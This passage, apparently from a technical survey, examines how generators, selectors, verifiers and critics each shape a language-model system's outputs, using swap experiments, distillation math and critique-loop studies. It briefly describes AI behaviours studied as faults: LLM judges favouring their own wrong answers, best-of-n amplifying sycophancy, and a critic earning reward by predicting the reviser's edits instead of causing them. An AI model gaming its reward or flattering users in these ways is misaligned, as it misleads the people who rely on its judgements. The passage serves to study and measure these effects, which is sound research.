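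Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. On a reading comprehension test, a small Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 30% of its vote, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. But some larger models did favour their own answers. On a general knowledge test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this estimate rests on only 50 questions. The control could also hide a preference for related models if some of the substituted answers came from the judge's own model family.

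### Style, familiarity and shared beliefs

In best-of-n, the reason a judge favours related text matters more than how strongly it does so. For example, a judge that responds to a familiar style can favour one candidate over another even when the same generator wrote both.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) studied cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. When asked separately which answer they had written, judges tended to pick the one they had preferred (correlation 0.63). This is weak evidence that recognition causes preference, because preference could also cause apparent recognition. *Style, Not Self* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models seemed to recognise their own work because they picked whichever answer they thought best. Its own finding is that surface cues explain how models attribute code to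 authors.

Mahbub and Feng got clearer evidence by editing the answers. When they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge chose it less often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so wording influences the choice, and a loss of quality can't explain most of the change.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference increased, although it should have disappeared if style were the whole explanation. They conclude that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. When they attached the judge's style of reasoning to the rival's correct answer, the three larger models became more likely to accept it, but the two smaller ones did not.

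Selection works poorly when the generator and judge share false beliefs. If both learned from text that mostly predates 2018, the judge may score "Jacob Zuma" highly as the name of South Africa's current president for the same reason that the generator wrote it. Drawing more candidates won't help, because the judge will keep choosing the shared mistake. Someone who sees only the outputs could attribute the error to the generator and never notice that the judge had also failed.

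The four-family experiment measured familiarity more directly, using the probability judges gave each token of an answer. Tokens from a relative's answer got about twice the probability of tokens from other families. Controlling for token probability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference, since a judge might rate a predictable answer highly for some other reason.

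If familiarity does raise scores, a selector can amplify its generator's habits without applying any separate standard. Suppose the two are the same model, and the score is c times the logarithm of the answer's probability. Exponential tilting then gives

$$p_{\text{system}}(y) \propto p_{\text{generator}}(y)\, e^{\beta c \log p_{\text{generator}}(y)} = p_{\text{generator}}(y)^{1+\beta c}.$$

With βc = 1, the system squares each probability and rescales. In the A, B, C example, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as sharpening the generator without any external signal. An investigator would correctly find that the selector favours A, but would find no quality that makes A better, because A is only what the generator already wrote most often.

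### Preferences that remain after the selector is gone

Best-of-n uses a lot of compute because the system generates n answers to return one. Developers can avoid this by *distillation*, which trains the generator to reproduce the selected outputs in a single draw. The simplest method, which Gui and colleagues describe, is to run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune the generator on the winners. With unlimited data and perfect training, the new model's distribution would equal the best-of-n distribution, so its outputs would reflect the selector's preferences even with no selector running.

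If the developer applies the same selector again after distillation, the effects compound. If an answer's percentile among the original generator's answers is F(y), it becomes F(y)ᵐ after perfect distillation of best-of-m, and F(y)ᵐⁿ after the developer applies best-of-n to the new generator. Sessa and colleagues use this to train in small steps. They repeatedly distil best-of-2, each time starting from the improved model, so ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024.

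The general rule for two stages is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{system}}(y)}{p_{\text{original}}(y)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y)}{p_{\text{original}}(y)} + \log \frac{p_{\text{system}}(y)}{p_{\text{trained}}(y)}.$$

The first term on the right is the weight that training gave the answer, and the second is the weight that the current selector gives it. Both are logarithms, so they add. If each stage is an exponential tilt, the total is β₁r₁(y) + β₂r₂(y), minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

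The table applies this to the A, B, C example. A developer distils best-of-2 into the original generator and then runs best-of-2 on the distilled generator, using the same selector both times.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After distillation | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Final system | 6% | 35% | 59% |
| Log-ratio from training | −0.69 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Log-ratio from current selection | −1.39 | −0.12 | 0.49 |
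| Total log-ratio | −2.08 | 0.15 | 1.08 |

The final outputs are exactly those of best-of-4 with the original generator. Selection raised C's share by 39 percentage points relative to the original generator but by 23 relative to the trained one, because the second comparison counts the other 16 as part of the generator. The baseline also determines whether selection appears to raise or lower B's share. The current selector makes B less common than it is in the trained generator's answers, but the two stages together make it more common than it was originally.

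Averages over the outputs don't simply add across the two stages. The KL divergence is 0.14 for the first stage and 0.16 for the second, but 0.56 for both together. The total exceeds the sum of the two because the final system concentrates on C, the answer that training had already favoured most.

One selection stage can also hide another's effect. Under tilting, a selector that rewards caveats cancels out an equally strong earlier one that penalised them, leaving the original distribution. Under best-of-n, the order of the stages also matters. Suppose one stage uses best-of-2 with C ranked highest and A lowest, and the other uses best-of-2 with the reverse ranking. Starting from the original generator, A's final probability is 44% if the selector that favours C acts first and 56% if it acts last.

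A generator trained against a faulty selector doesn't always learn the selector's faults. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with rewards from a test suite that always accepted certain wrong programs. Over 400 training steps, the rate of these rewarded errors stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. The untrained models had already written the same wrong programs, but an investigator who saw only a trained model might have blamed the tests for them. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

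### Choosing a baseline

"The selector is responsible for C" is meaningful only if we specify what the system is being compared with. "Running the current selector raises C's share from 36% to 59%" and "training raised it from 20% to 36%" are both well defined. They describe different effects, and neither gives the generator's true tendency, because the original generator was also a product of earlier training.

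An investigator needs samples from the intermediate model to divide the total between the stages. The original model and the final system alone are consistent with any intermediate model that covers the same answers, just as the final outputs are consistent with many generators when the generator is unknown.

When predicting the immediate effect of a change, the system's history doesn't matter, and the current generator is the correct baseline. If C is a bad answer, a developer can cut its share to 36% by turning off the selector, whether the generator learned to write C in pretraining or from an earlier selector.

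Knowing the history of the two models helps predict the effect of changing either one. If the developer retrains the generator to avoid C but keeps using the old reward model in training, the tendency may return. Replacing one Llama-based reward model with another could leave an inherited preference in place.

Some generators are trained to work with a selector. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a generator to improve its best-of-n output rather than each individual answer. Such a generator could learn to take risks, because one success among n attempts is enough. If the developer turned off the selector, users would see the failed attempts too, and the generator might look worse than one trained without a selector.

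## Which experiments can measure each part's contribution?

A developer who can run the generator and selector separately can replace one, keep the other fixed, and see how the results change. Because a new selector may help one generator more than another, a *swap experiment* tests all four combinations of an old and a new generator with an old and a new selector on the same prompts.

### The two-by-two swap

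Let R(g, s) be the system's result with generator g and selector s, such as the share of problems it solves, with 0 for an old part and 1 for a new one. Replacing the selector changes the result by R(0,1) − R(0,0) with the old generator and by R(1,1) − R(1,0) with the new one. The average of these changes is the selector's *main effect*, and the difference between them is the *interaction*:

$$I = \big[R(1,1) - R(1,0)\big] - \big[R(0,1) - R(0,0)\big].$$

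If the interaction is zero, replacing the selector has the same effect with either generator, and replacing the generator has the same effect with either selector. The statistician Frank Yates extended these definitions to more factors, as *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) explains. With three parts, the main effect of each part is its average effect across the four combinations of the other two.

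Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, ran this experiment on a coding agent. One language model wrote a patch for a reported bug and then a test to judge the patch. The researchers trained it to do both better. They then used the original model for one task and the trained model for the other, and tested each combination on 270 software issues held out of training.

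| Patch writer | Verifier | Issues resolved | Chosen patch correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 31.9% | 52% |
| Original | Trained | 36.5% | 66% |
| Trained | Original | 38.5% | 58% |
| Trained | Trained | 43.0% | 72% |

The trained verifier raised the share of issues resolved by 4.6 points with the original patch writer and by 4.5 points with the trained one. The interaction was therefore −0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 2.4.

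*Shapley shares* can divide the total gain of 11.1 points between the parts by averaging each part's contribution over every order of replacement. The verifier adds 4.6 points if the developer replaces it first and 4.5 if last, so its share is 4.55. The patch writer adds 6.6 points if replaced first and 6.5 if last, so its share is 6.55. With two parts, these shares equal the main effects.

Shapley shares can hide an interaction. If neither replacement had helped alone but both together had still raised the rate to 43.0%, each part's share would have been 5.55 points. Those shares would be close to the real ones, even though replacing only one part would have been useless. It's therefore best to report all four results.

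The same method works for larger systems. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tested all 16 combinations of keeping or replacing four modules of an agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components and found that adding a planning component lowered performance on average. A component for reflecting on earlier steps had a share of 0.065 on a mathematics benchmark but 0.004 on a question-answering one, so shares from one task may not apply to another.

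### Additive on which scale?

The data are consistent with both additive and multiplicative effects, although Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the two contributions "add rather than multiply". The fully trained system would resolve 43.1% of issues if the effects added, and 44.1% if they multiplied, that is, if the verifier's 14.4% relative improvement with the original patch writer also applied to the trained one. The observed rate of 43.0% is closer to the additive prediction, but the multiplicative prediction implies an interaction of only about +1 point, which is well inside the confidence interval.

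Effects that add on one scale usually interact on another. The verifier helped both patch writers almost equally in percentage points, but the relative improvement was 14.4% for the original patch writer and 11.7% for the trained one. Percentage points are more useful for predicting how many extra issues a system will resolve, while ratios are more natural if the parts affect quantities that multiply.

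An interaction is also harder to measure than a main effect. If the four results are independent and equally noisy, the interaction has twice the standard error, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many prompts.

The swap also doesn't show how the verifier helped. Mohsin and colleagues think it changed which patch the agent returned, not which patches the agent generated. But the rates in the first and last rows are the models' single-attempt rates, and the agent also uses the verifier to decide whether to revise a patch, look elsewhere or stop. Some of the verifier's 4.55 points may therefore come from better patches.

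### Coverage and selection quality

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. *Selection quality* is the share of those problems for which the selector returns a correct candidate. The system's accuracy is the product of the two. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that a better selector can bring accuracy closer to coverage, but only new candidates can raise coverage.

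Mohsin and colleagues measured both on eight attempts at each issue, with each version of the model choosing among its own patches.

| Model | Coverage | Chosen patch correct | Random patch correct | Selection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 33.5% | 26.0% | 0.72 |
| After fine-tuning | 51.1% | 38.5% | 30.2% | 0.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 50.5% | 36.0% | 0.83 |

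Improving only coverage from the original model's level to the final model's would have added 10.0 percentage points, and improving only selection quality would have added 5.4. Improving both added 17.0. The extra 1.6 points come from better selection on the newly covered issues, so an interaction in percentage points can arise even if coverage and selection quality improve independently.

Selection quality also depends on the generator, because a selector is more likely to succeed when more candidates are correct. Picking at random would have given a selection quality of 0.56 with the original model's patches and 0.59 with the final model's. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests measuring how much the selector closes the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice. With a randomly chosen patch as the single attempt, the original verifier closed 36%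 of the gap and the final one closed 59%. This measure accounts for how often a random choice would succeed, but the final verifier's incorrect patches may still have been easier to reject.

### Frozen candidate banks

Mohsin and colleagues also had each verifier judge the same *frozen bank* of correct and incorrect patches, which included mistakes by several generators. The original verifier rejected 70.0% of the incorrect patches and accepted 68.0% of the correct ones, while the final verifier rejected 87.4% and accepted 80.0%. The final verifier hadn't simply become stricter, because both rates rose, and the improvement can't have come from easier candidates, because the patches were the same.

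The result still depends on what is in the bank. The final verifier rejected 91% of faulty patches made with the kinds of edits used in its training, but only 74% of natural mistakes by independent generators. A bank containing only the first kind of patch would overstate how well the verifier works in use.

A frozen bank can also test small changes to a selector. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had several language models judge the same 1,920 programs under strict and lenient instructions. The instructions affected whether the judges overrated the programs they selected, so a selector's prompt should count as part of the selector in a swap.

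### When stronger generators make verification harder

The coding experiment found no clear interaction, but other studies have found large ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models and GPT-4o in every generator-verifier pairing. Their 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 language reasoning problems. Each verifier reasoned about a solution before judging whether it was correct.

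Stronger generators' errors were harder for verifiers to detect. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per problem from each, so the difference can't be due to the strong generators failing only on harder problems.

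They suggest that weak generators make more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves or getting basic arithmetic wrong, while strong generators more often make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently. In support of this, a language model that checked the wrong solutions found fewer surface errors in those from stronger generators.

The effect can remove most of a generator's advantage. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B without a verifier. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. The verifier therefore improved the smaller model's accuracy by 7.8 points more than the larger model's, an interaction of −7.8 points. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since the larger model had less room to improve, but a ceiling can't explain the drop in rejected errors.

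GPT-4o was often a much better verifier than the small Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank with strong generators because neither verifier helped them much. A developer who tests verifiers with only one generator could miss this difference.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested every pairing of 12 models as generator and verifier. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, so similarity matters as well as strength. Models also gained little from checking their own answers. In a wider comparison, 96% of Qwen3's ordinary solutions contained phrases such as "let me check", against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that already checks its work as it writes may leave little for a separate verifier to add, and an experiment that swaps generators or verifiers would credit that checking to the generator.

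These findings don't necessarily conflict with the coding experiment. The coding verifier ran tests instead of only reading a solution, which may make it harder to mislead with plausible reasoning. The confidence interval also allows for a verifier effect up to 2.6 points smaller with the trained patch writer.

### Simpler designs

A developer who has only one generator and one selector can still learn something about each.

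| Design | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Set n to 1 | The generator's results without selection | The single answer comes from the same prompt and sampling settings as the candidates. |
| Vary n | Whether coverage or selection limits the results | The generator behaves the same at every n. |
| Pick a candidate at random | How much the selector adds beyond chance | The selector doesn't influence which candidates the generator writes. |
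| Log the rejected candidates | Which good answers the selector missed, and what another selector would have chosen | The log is complete, and the selector doesn't influence the candidates. |
| Hide the candidates from the selector | How well the selector would do by answering the question itself | The selector is a model that can write answers. |

The result of setting n to 1 can depend heavily on the sampling settings. In the coding study, the first attempt always used the model's most probable next token, while the other seven attempts were random samples. The original model's first attempt succeeded 31.9% of the time, but a random choice from all eight succeeded 26.0% of the time. Choosing with the verifier gave 33.5%, so the verifier appears to add 1.6 points compared with the first attempt, or 7.5 compared with a random choice.

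**Varying n.** If a generator answers a question correctly 10% of the time, at least one of its n answers is correct 34% of the time at n = 4 and 81% at n = 16. Accuracy may not rise with coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer. When *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) increased n from 8 to 16 for a model answering questions about videos, coverage rose from 78.8% to 82.5%, but the accuracy of a majority vote rose only from 58.9% to 59.0%.

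**Random selection.** *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four its top score, the system picks one at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. The judge might still seem accurate when tested on answers to different prompts. To compare a judge with random selection, a developer can average the quality of all the candidates for each prompt, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does, instead of drawing random answers.

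**Logging rejected candidates.** Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared selectors on 2,888 sets of five programs. The first program in each set was correct 72.3% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.1%. Selecting with a language model raised accuracy over the first program by 3.5 percentage points, and selecting with model-written tests raised it by 2.7. Despite these similar gains, the language model replaced a wrong program with a correct one 199 times and a correct program with a wrong one 98 times, compared with 80 and 2 times for the tests.

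Random selection and logs can both mislead when the selector influences the search. In another of Mohsin and colleagues' experiments, the verifier's scores determined when the agent stopped and which parts of the code it abandoned. A different verifier would have led to different candidates, so one couldn't tell from the logs how the agent would have performed with it. The same problem affects critique loops, where the critic's comments shape the next answer.

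Hiding the candidate answers can test whether a language model asked to choose among them is solving the problem itself. In one test in *Selecting or Solving?*, Muse Spark 1.1 chose among another model's answers with 87.2% accuracy, about 8 points better than a majority vote. It was about one point more accurate when it answered the questions without seeing the candidates. About 4 points of its accuracy as a selector came from correct answers that weren't among the candidates. Much of the apparent benefit of selection therefore came from using a better model.

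### From performance to preferences

Swapping one part and counting the problems solved measures how much that part helps, but not which answers it favors. The two selectors in Hu's comparison produced similar gains but made very different choices. A selector's preferences also can't affect the final answer when all the candidates agree, which Hu found happened 87.5% of the time with five candidates on a set of hard science questions.

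To study a trait such as length, a developer can run the same four combinations and measure the trait instead of correctness. In the earlier length example, the old generator's answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and the old selector's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length. Suppose a new generator averages 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and a new selector ignores length. With n = 16, the results are:

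| Generator | Selector | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 342 tokens |
| Old | New | 300 tokens |
| New | Old | 221 tokens |
| New | New | 200 tokens |

By Shapley shares, the new generator accounts for 110.5 of the 142 tokens saved and the new selector for 31.5. Replacing the selector saves 42 tokens with the old generator but only 21 with the new one. As before, halving the spread of lengths halves the old selector's effect, so an interaction can occur even if a selector's preferences haven't changed.

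To measure flattery, the developer could use prompts in which the user states a false belief and count how often the system agrees. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n increases flattery when flattering answers are especially common among the generator's highest-scoring answers.

Suppose one generator flatters 20% of the time and another 5%. With n = 4, a selector that always picks a flattering answer when it can raises these rates to 59% and 19%. The increase is much larger for the first generator in percentage points, but larger for the second relative to its starting rate. The developer would still need counterfactual pairs to find out whether the selector rewards flattery itself.

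Measuring several traits at once is useful here, as it is when correcting a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from an average of 877 characters to 734. If a developer swapped in such a generator and measured only length, the change would look like an improvement.

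## Who is the author of an answer revised after criticism?

In a critique loop, the generator, the critic and the reviser can each contribute to the final answer. Logs show what each wrote, but not whether a comment caused an edit. To find out, an investigator has to rerun the reviser on the same draft without the comment.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give an example of mixed authorship in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The task is to describe the setting of a story about a king. The draft places the story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer names the game as Minecraft. The critique prompts the correction but doesn't mention Minecraft, which appears in the story.

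### The loop as a chain

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, describe the loop as a chain in which the draft d depends on the prompt x, the critique c on the prompt and draft, and the final answer y on all three. The probability of a final answer is then

$$p_{\text{system}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{d}\sum_{c} p_{\text{generator}}(d \mid x)\; p_{\text{critic}}(c \mid x,d)\; p_{\text{reviser}}(y \mid x,d,c).$$

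The sums cover every draft and critique that could have led to y.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as common as it is in a single draw, but a critique loop has no such limit. Suppose a generator trained mostly on text from before 2018 names Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president in 0.1% of its answers. Best-of-4 could raise that to 0.4% at most. If a critic with a search engine supplies the name and the reviser adopts it 95% of the time, about 95% of the final answers will name him.

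The log-ratio is also harder to interpret. Under tilting, an answer's log-ratio depends on the selector's score and a constant for the prompt. In a critique loop, it depends on what the critic asks for and on what the reviser does in response. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a caveat, 60% of final answers do, and the reviser never removes one. The log-ratio for caveats is log 3, or 1.10. Half of the drafts that lacked a caveat must have gained one, but this could happen in very different ways:

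| Drafts without a caveat for which the critic requests one | Reviser adds it when the critic requests it | Reviser adds it when the critic doesn't | Final answers with a caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | – | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0% | – | 50% | 60% |

The critic always requests a caveat in the first row and never requests one in the last, yet the drafts and final answers look the same in both. The critic may also have requested something other than a caveat. If it writes "make sure this is right", one reviser might check the date and another might just add a caveat.

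The logged comments would tell these rows apart, because they show how often the critic requests a caveat and how often one then appears. But a critic tends to comment on drafts that need work, and the reviser might have fixed those drafts anyway. A better measure keeps the draft and reviser fixed:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{reviser}}(y \mid x,d,c)}{p_{\text{reviser}}(y \mid x,d,\text{no critique})}.$$

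This log-ratio is positive if the critique made the revision more likely. It is easier to compute than the log-ratio of a best-of-n system, because the reviser writes the final text and its token probabilities give both terms. However, it would be zero for a reviser that ignores all criticism, whatever the critic's objective.

### How revisers respond to exact feedback

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied revisers separately from critics by replacing the critic with software that is always right. In one task, a model had to reach an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each attempt, the software reported the current count, the target, the number of words to add or cut, and any missing phrases. Other tasks set rules about particular words and sentences. The researchers tested 19 models and allowed up to eight revisions.

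Average success across the tasks ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker models' drafts don't fully explain this gap, because when two small models revised the same set of drafts, one succeeded 85.4% of the time and the other 8.3%.

The team then gave models fixed drafts and varied only the requested change in length. Each model had its own pattern, which recurred on new texts. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when told to shorten and add too little when told to lengthen. The related Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for every tested request from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

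Such patterns can make a neutral critic look biased. Suppose a critic requests 20 more words for half of the drafts and 20 fewer for the rest. If the reviser adds only 10 words when asked to add 20, but cuts 25 when asked to cut 20, the final answers will be 7.5 words shorter than the drafts on average. Someone who compared only the drafts and final answers might conclude that the critic preferred brevity.

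### Does the content of the critique matter?

A second attempt may improve an answer regardless of the critique's content. Researchers can test this by having the same reviser work on the same draft with no critique, with an irrelevant one, or with only a pass-or-fail verdict.

Saunders and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind between revisions based on a critique and *direct refinements*, in which the model saw only the question and its earlier answer. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text. Critiques seemed to help only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. But writing eight direct refinements and keeping the one the model rated least likely to contain a flaw appeared to work at least as well, for roughly the same compute. The results were noisy, and small models barely improved with either method.

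This made direct revision a strong alternative for improving answers. It doesn't show that the critiques had no effect on the text, because two methods can produce equally good summaries with different content.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete set of controls on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. The same 8-billion-parameter model revised the same drafts, which scored an average of 72.33.

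| What the reviser received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A general request to improve clarity, relevance and so on | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| A critique of this answer | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement occurred without any critique, and the rest depended on a critique of the answer being revised. A critique of a different answer produced less improvement than no critique, which suggests that the reviser followed some of the irrelevant advice. A mismatched critique is therefore not a neutral baseline, and it helps to run a no-critique control as well.

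Other recent tests also find that the content of criticism matters, though by varying amounts. Yang and colleagues found that a critic with only 0.6 billion parameters improved results by about 4 to 11 points over revision without a critique on five tasks, including planning meetings and speeding up programs. They didn't test an irrelevant critique. *iFlip* (2026) revised texts repeatedly to change the label that a classifier would give them. Random feedback worked only slightly better than none. Directing the edits to the most important words instead of the least important ones raised the success rate by only about 1%, but it reduced the amount of editing by 11%. The content of feedback can therefore affect how a model revises a text even when it hardly affects whether the revision succeeds.

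In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to explain an answer's flaws, suggest a change and then rewrite the answer. It improved 73.5% of answers, while a version trained only to rewrite improved 62.4%. Removing just the explanation lowered the rate to 60.5%, and removing just the suggestion lowered it to 61.6%. The same model wrote the comments and the revision, so the comments couldn't have supplied knowledge the reviser lacked. Writing them may instead have helped the model plan its changes.

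### What a bare verdict can do

A reviser may change an answer just because someone questioned it. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models performed worse after such challenges, even though the question "Are you sure?" contains no information about what might be wrong. If a reviser replaces a correct answer after a comment like this, the critic caused the change but the reviser supplied the new answer.

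İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested what small models need to repair a program. The study used three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-problem pairs in which the model had already failed eight times. Each model got four more attempts under each condition.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Pairings solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
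| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |

The facts clearly helped compared with generic bullet points in the same format. But the models did equally well when they started afresh, so the facts may have helped mainly by undoing the harm of showing the failed program. A follow-up that tested only the instruction about the failure produced a net gain of three solved pairings, which could easily be chance.

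These results suggest that a draft can strongly influence the revision even when the draft is wrong. The evidence about content is tentative because the effect of content reversed in a small separate sample. Larger models may also make better use of a failed attempt.

### Better critics or better revisers?

Kim and colleagues also used 1,000 writing tasks to measure how much the sizes of the critic and reviser mattered. In five comparisons, they replaced a smaller critic with a larger one and kept the draft and reviser the same. In four others, they replaced the reviser and kept the draft and critique the same. A language model rated each critique without seeing the revision, then rated how closely the revision followed the critique. The table gives average changes on a 10-point scale.

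| Change | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger reviser | Same critique | +1.29 | +0.39 |

Larger critics wrote higher-rated critiques than smaller critics in every comparison, but their critiques improved the answers only slightly more. Given the same critiques, larger revisers followed them much more closely than smaller revisers did and improved the answers more.

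The averages exaggerate the contrast because some of the increases in reviser size were larger. With Qwen models, replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion one added 0.09 points, and then replacing the reviser in the same way added 0.31. With Llama models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 0.15 for the critic and 0.32 for the reviser. If the developer replaces the critic first, it accounts for 23% of the combined gain with Qwen and 31% with Llama. A larger reviser might also have written a better second version without any critique, so its gain may not all come from using the critique well.

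One example shows why a better-rated critique can be less useful. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the reviser made most of these changes. The larger critic proposed coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. Its critique was rated higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser made only a few isolated changes and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's. Kim and colleagues deliberately looked for such cases, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is.

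Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between critics and revisers. On the program-speeding task, results ranged over 50 points when they varied the size of the Qwen3 model used as the reviser, but only 4 when they varied the size of the critic. The smallest critic was nearly as useful as the largest, but removing the critique altogether lowered the results by about 10 points.

A weak reviser can also introduce its own errors. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a 0.6-billion-parameter reviser made a draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique wasn't misleading, but the reviser damaged correct parts of the draft while trying to apply the critique. In the other nine, the reviser followed bad advice that a 32-billion-parameter reviser ignored. The same mistake by a critic could therefore appear in one system's answers but not another's.

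### TAIScore: training a critic for a particular reviser

Kim and colleagues' response was to train the critic for the reviser that would use its comments. Their reward, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), comes from a language model that reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision together. The judge first rates four things:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
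- whether the reviser followed it
- whether the part of the answer it addressed improved
- whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the prompt

It then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which serves as the reward.

During training, the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same reviser applies each one. Reinforcement learning then makes critiques that score above the group's average more likely. Comparing critiques within the group keeps the critic from being rewarded for an easy draft or a skilful reviser.

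The team compared this reward with one based only on whether the revision improved on the draft, and another based only on the critique's quality. They also used the revisions to train the generator, which is the same model as the reviser, to write better first drafts. Both began at 72.33 on WritingBench.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Generator's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 120 billion parameters | +1.49 | 75.41 |
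| 8 billion, rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| 8 billion, rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| 8 billion, rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |

Alternating between training the critic and the generator for three rounds raised the last figure to 76.72. Human judges preferred the TAIScore-trained generator to the original on 42 of 50 prompts, and the original on only three. The generator's score rose by 3.63 points when the team trained it with a critic tailored to it as the reviser, but by 2.75 and 2.29 points with critics tailored to two smaller revisers.

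Tying a critic's reward to what the reviser can fix makes the critic more useful but harder to interpret. A TAIScore critic gets more reward for pointing out a small flaw that the reviser can fix than a serious one that it can't. If the critic doesn't mention a flaw, it may have missed the flaw or learned that mentioning it doesn't increase its reward.

TAIScore also doesn't establish that the critique caused the edit. Suppose the reviser always adds an example. All four revisions will contain one, but a critique gets credit for the example only if it requested one. The critic could therefore earn a higher reward by predicting what the reviser would do anyway. Comparing each revision with one written without a critique would reveal this.

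Training the generator on the revisions makes its first drafts reflect some of the critic's influence, just as distillation makes them reflect a selector's preferences.

### WebLoop: separate rewards for diagnosis and helpfulness

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WebLoop, which trains a single model to generate, criticise and revise interactive web pages. Software tests each page in a browser, but the critic receives only the requirements and the page's code. It judges whether the page meets each requirement and suggests a fix for any that the page fails.

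WebLoop gives the critic separate rewards for diagnosis (D) and helpfulness (H). When a page meets some requirements but not others,

$$D = \text{share of unmet requirements it identifies} + \text{share of met requirements it identifies} - 1.$$

A critic that correctly identifies 80% of the unmet requirements and 70% of the met ones has a D of 0.5, while one that marks everything as unmet has a D of zero. D doesn't depend on the reviser. H is the average test score of three revisions based on the critique, minus the draft's score, so it depends on the reviser and includes any improvement the reviser would have made without the critique. That improvement is the same on average for every critique of a given draft, so it cancels when training compares those critiques.

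The critic trains on D alone for the first 15 updates and then on H + 0.2D. The table compares this schedule with other ways of training a 9-billion-parameter model, based on the final pages for two benchmarks.

| Training | WebRise score | WebGen-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critique | 40.0 | 26.7% |
| Critic rewarded for diagnosis only | 40.5 | 33.2% |
| Critic rewarded for helpfulness only | 38.0 | 34.6% |
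| Both rewards from the start | 39.5 | 33.2% |
| Diagnosis first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9% |

The advantage over revision without a critique is large on WebGen-Bench but only 1.5 points on WebRise. The models being compared were trained separately, so the difference includes any effect of critic training on the model's other skills.

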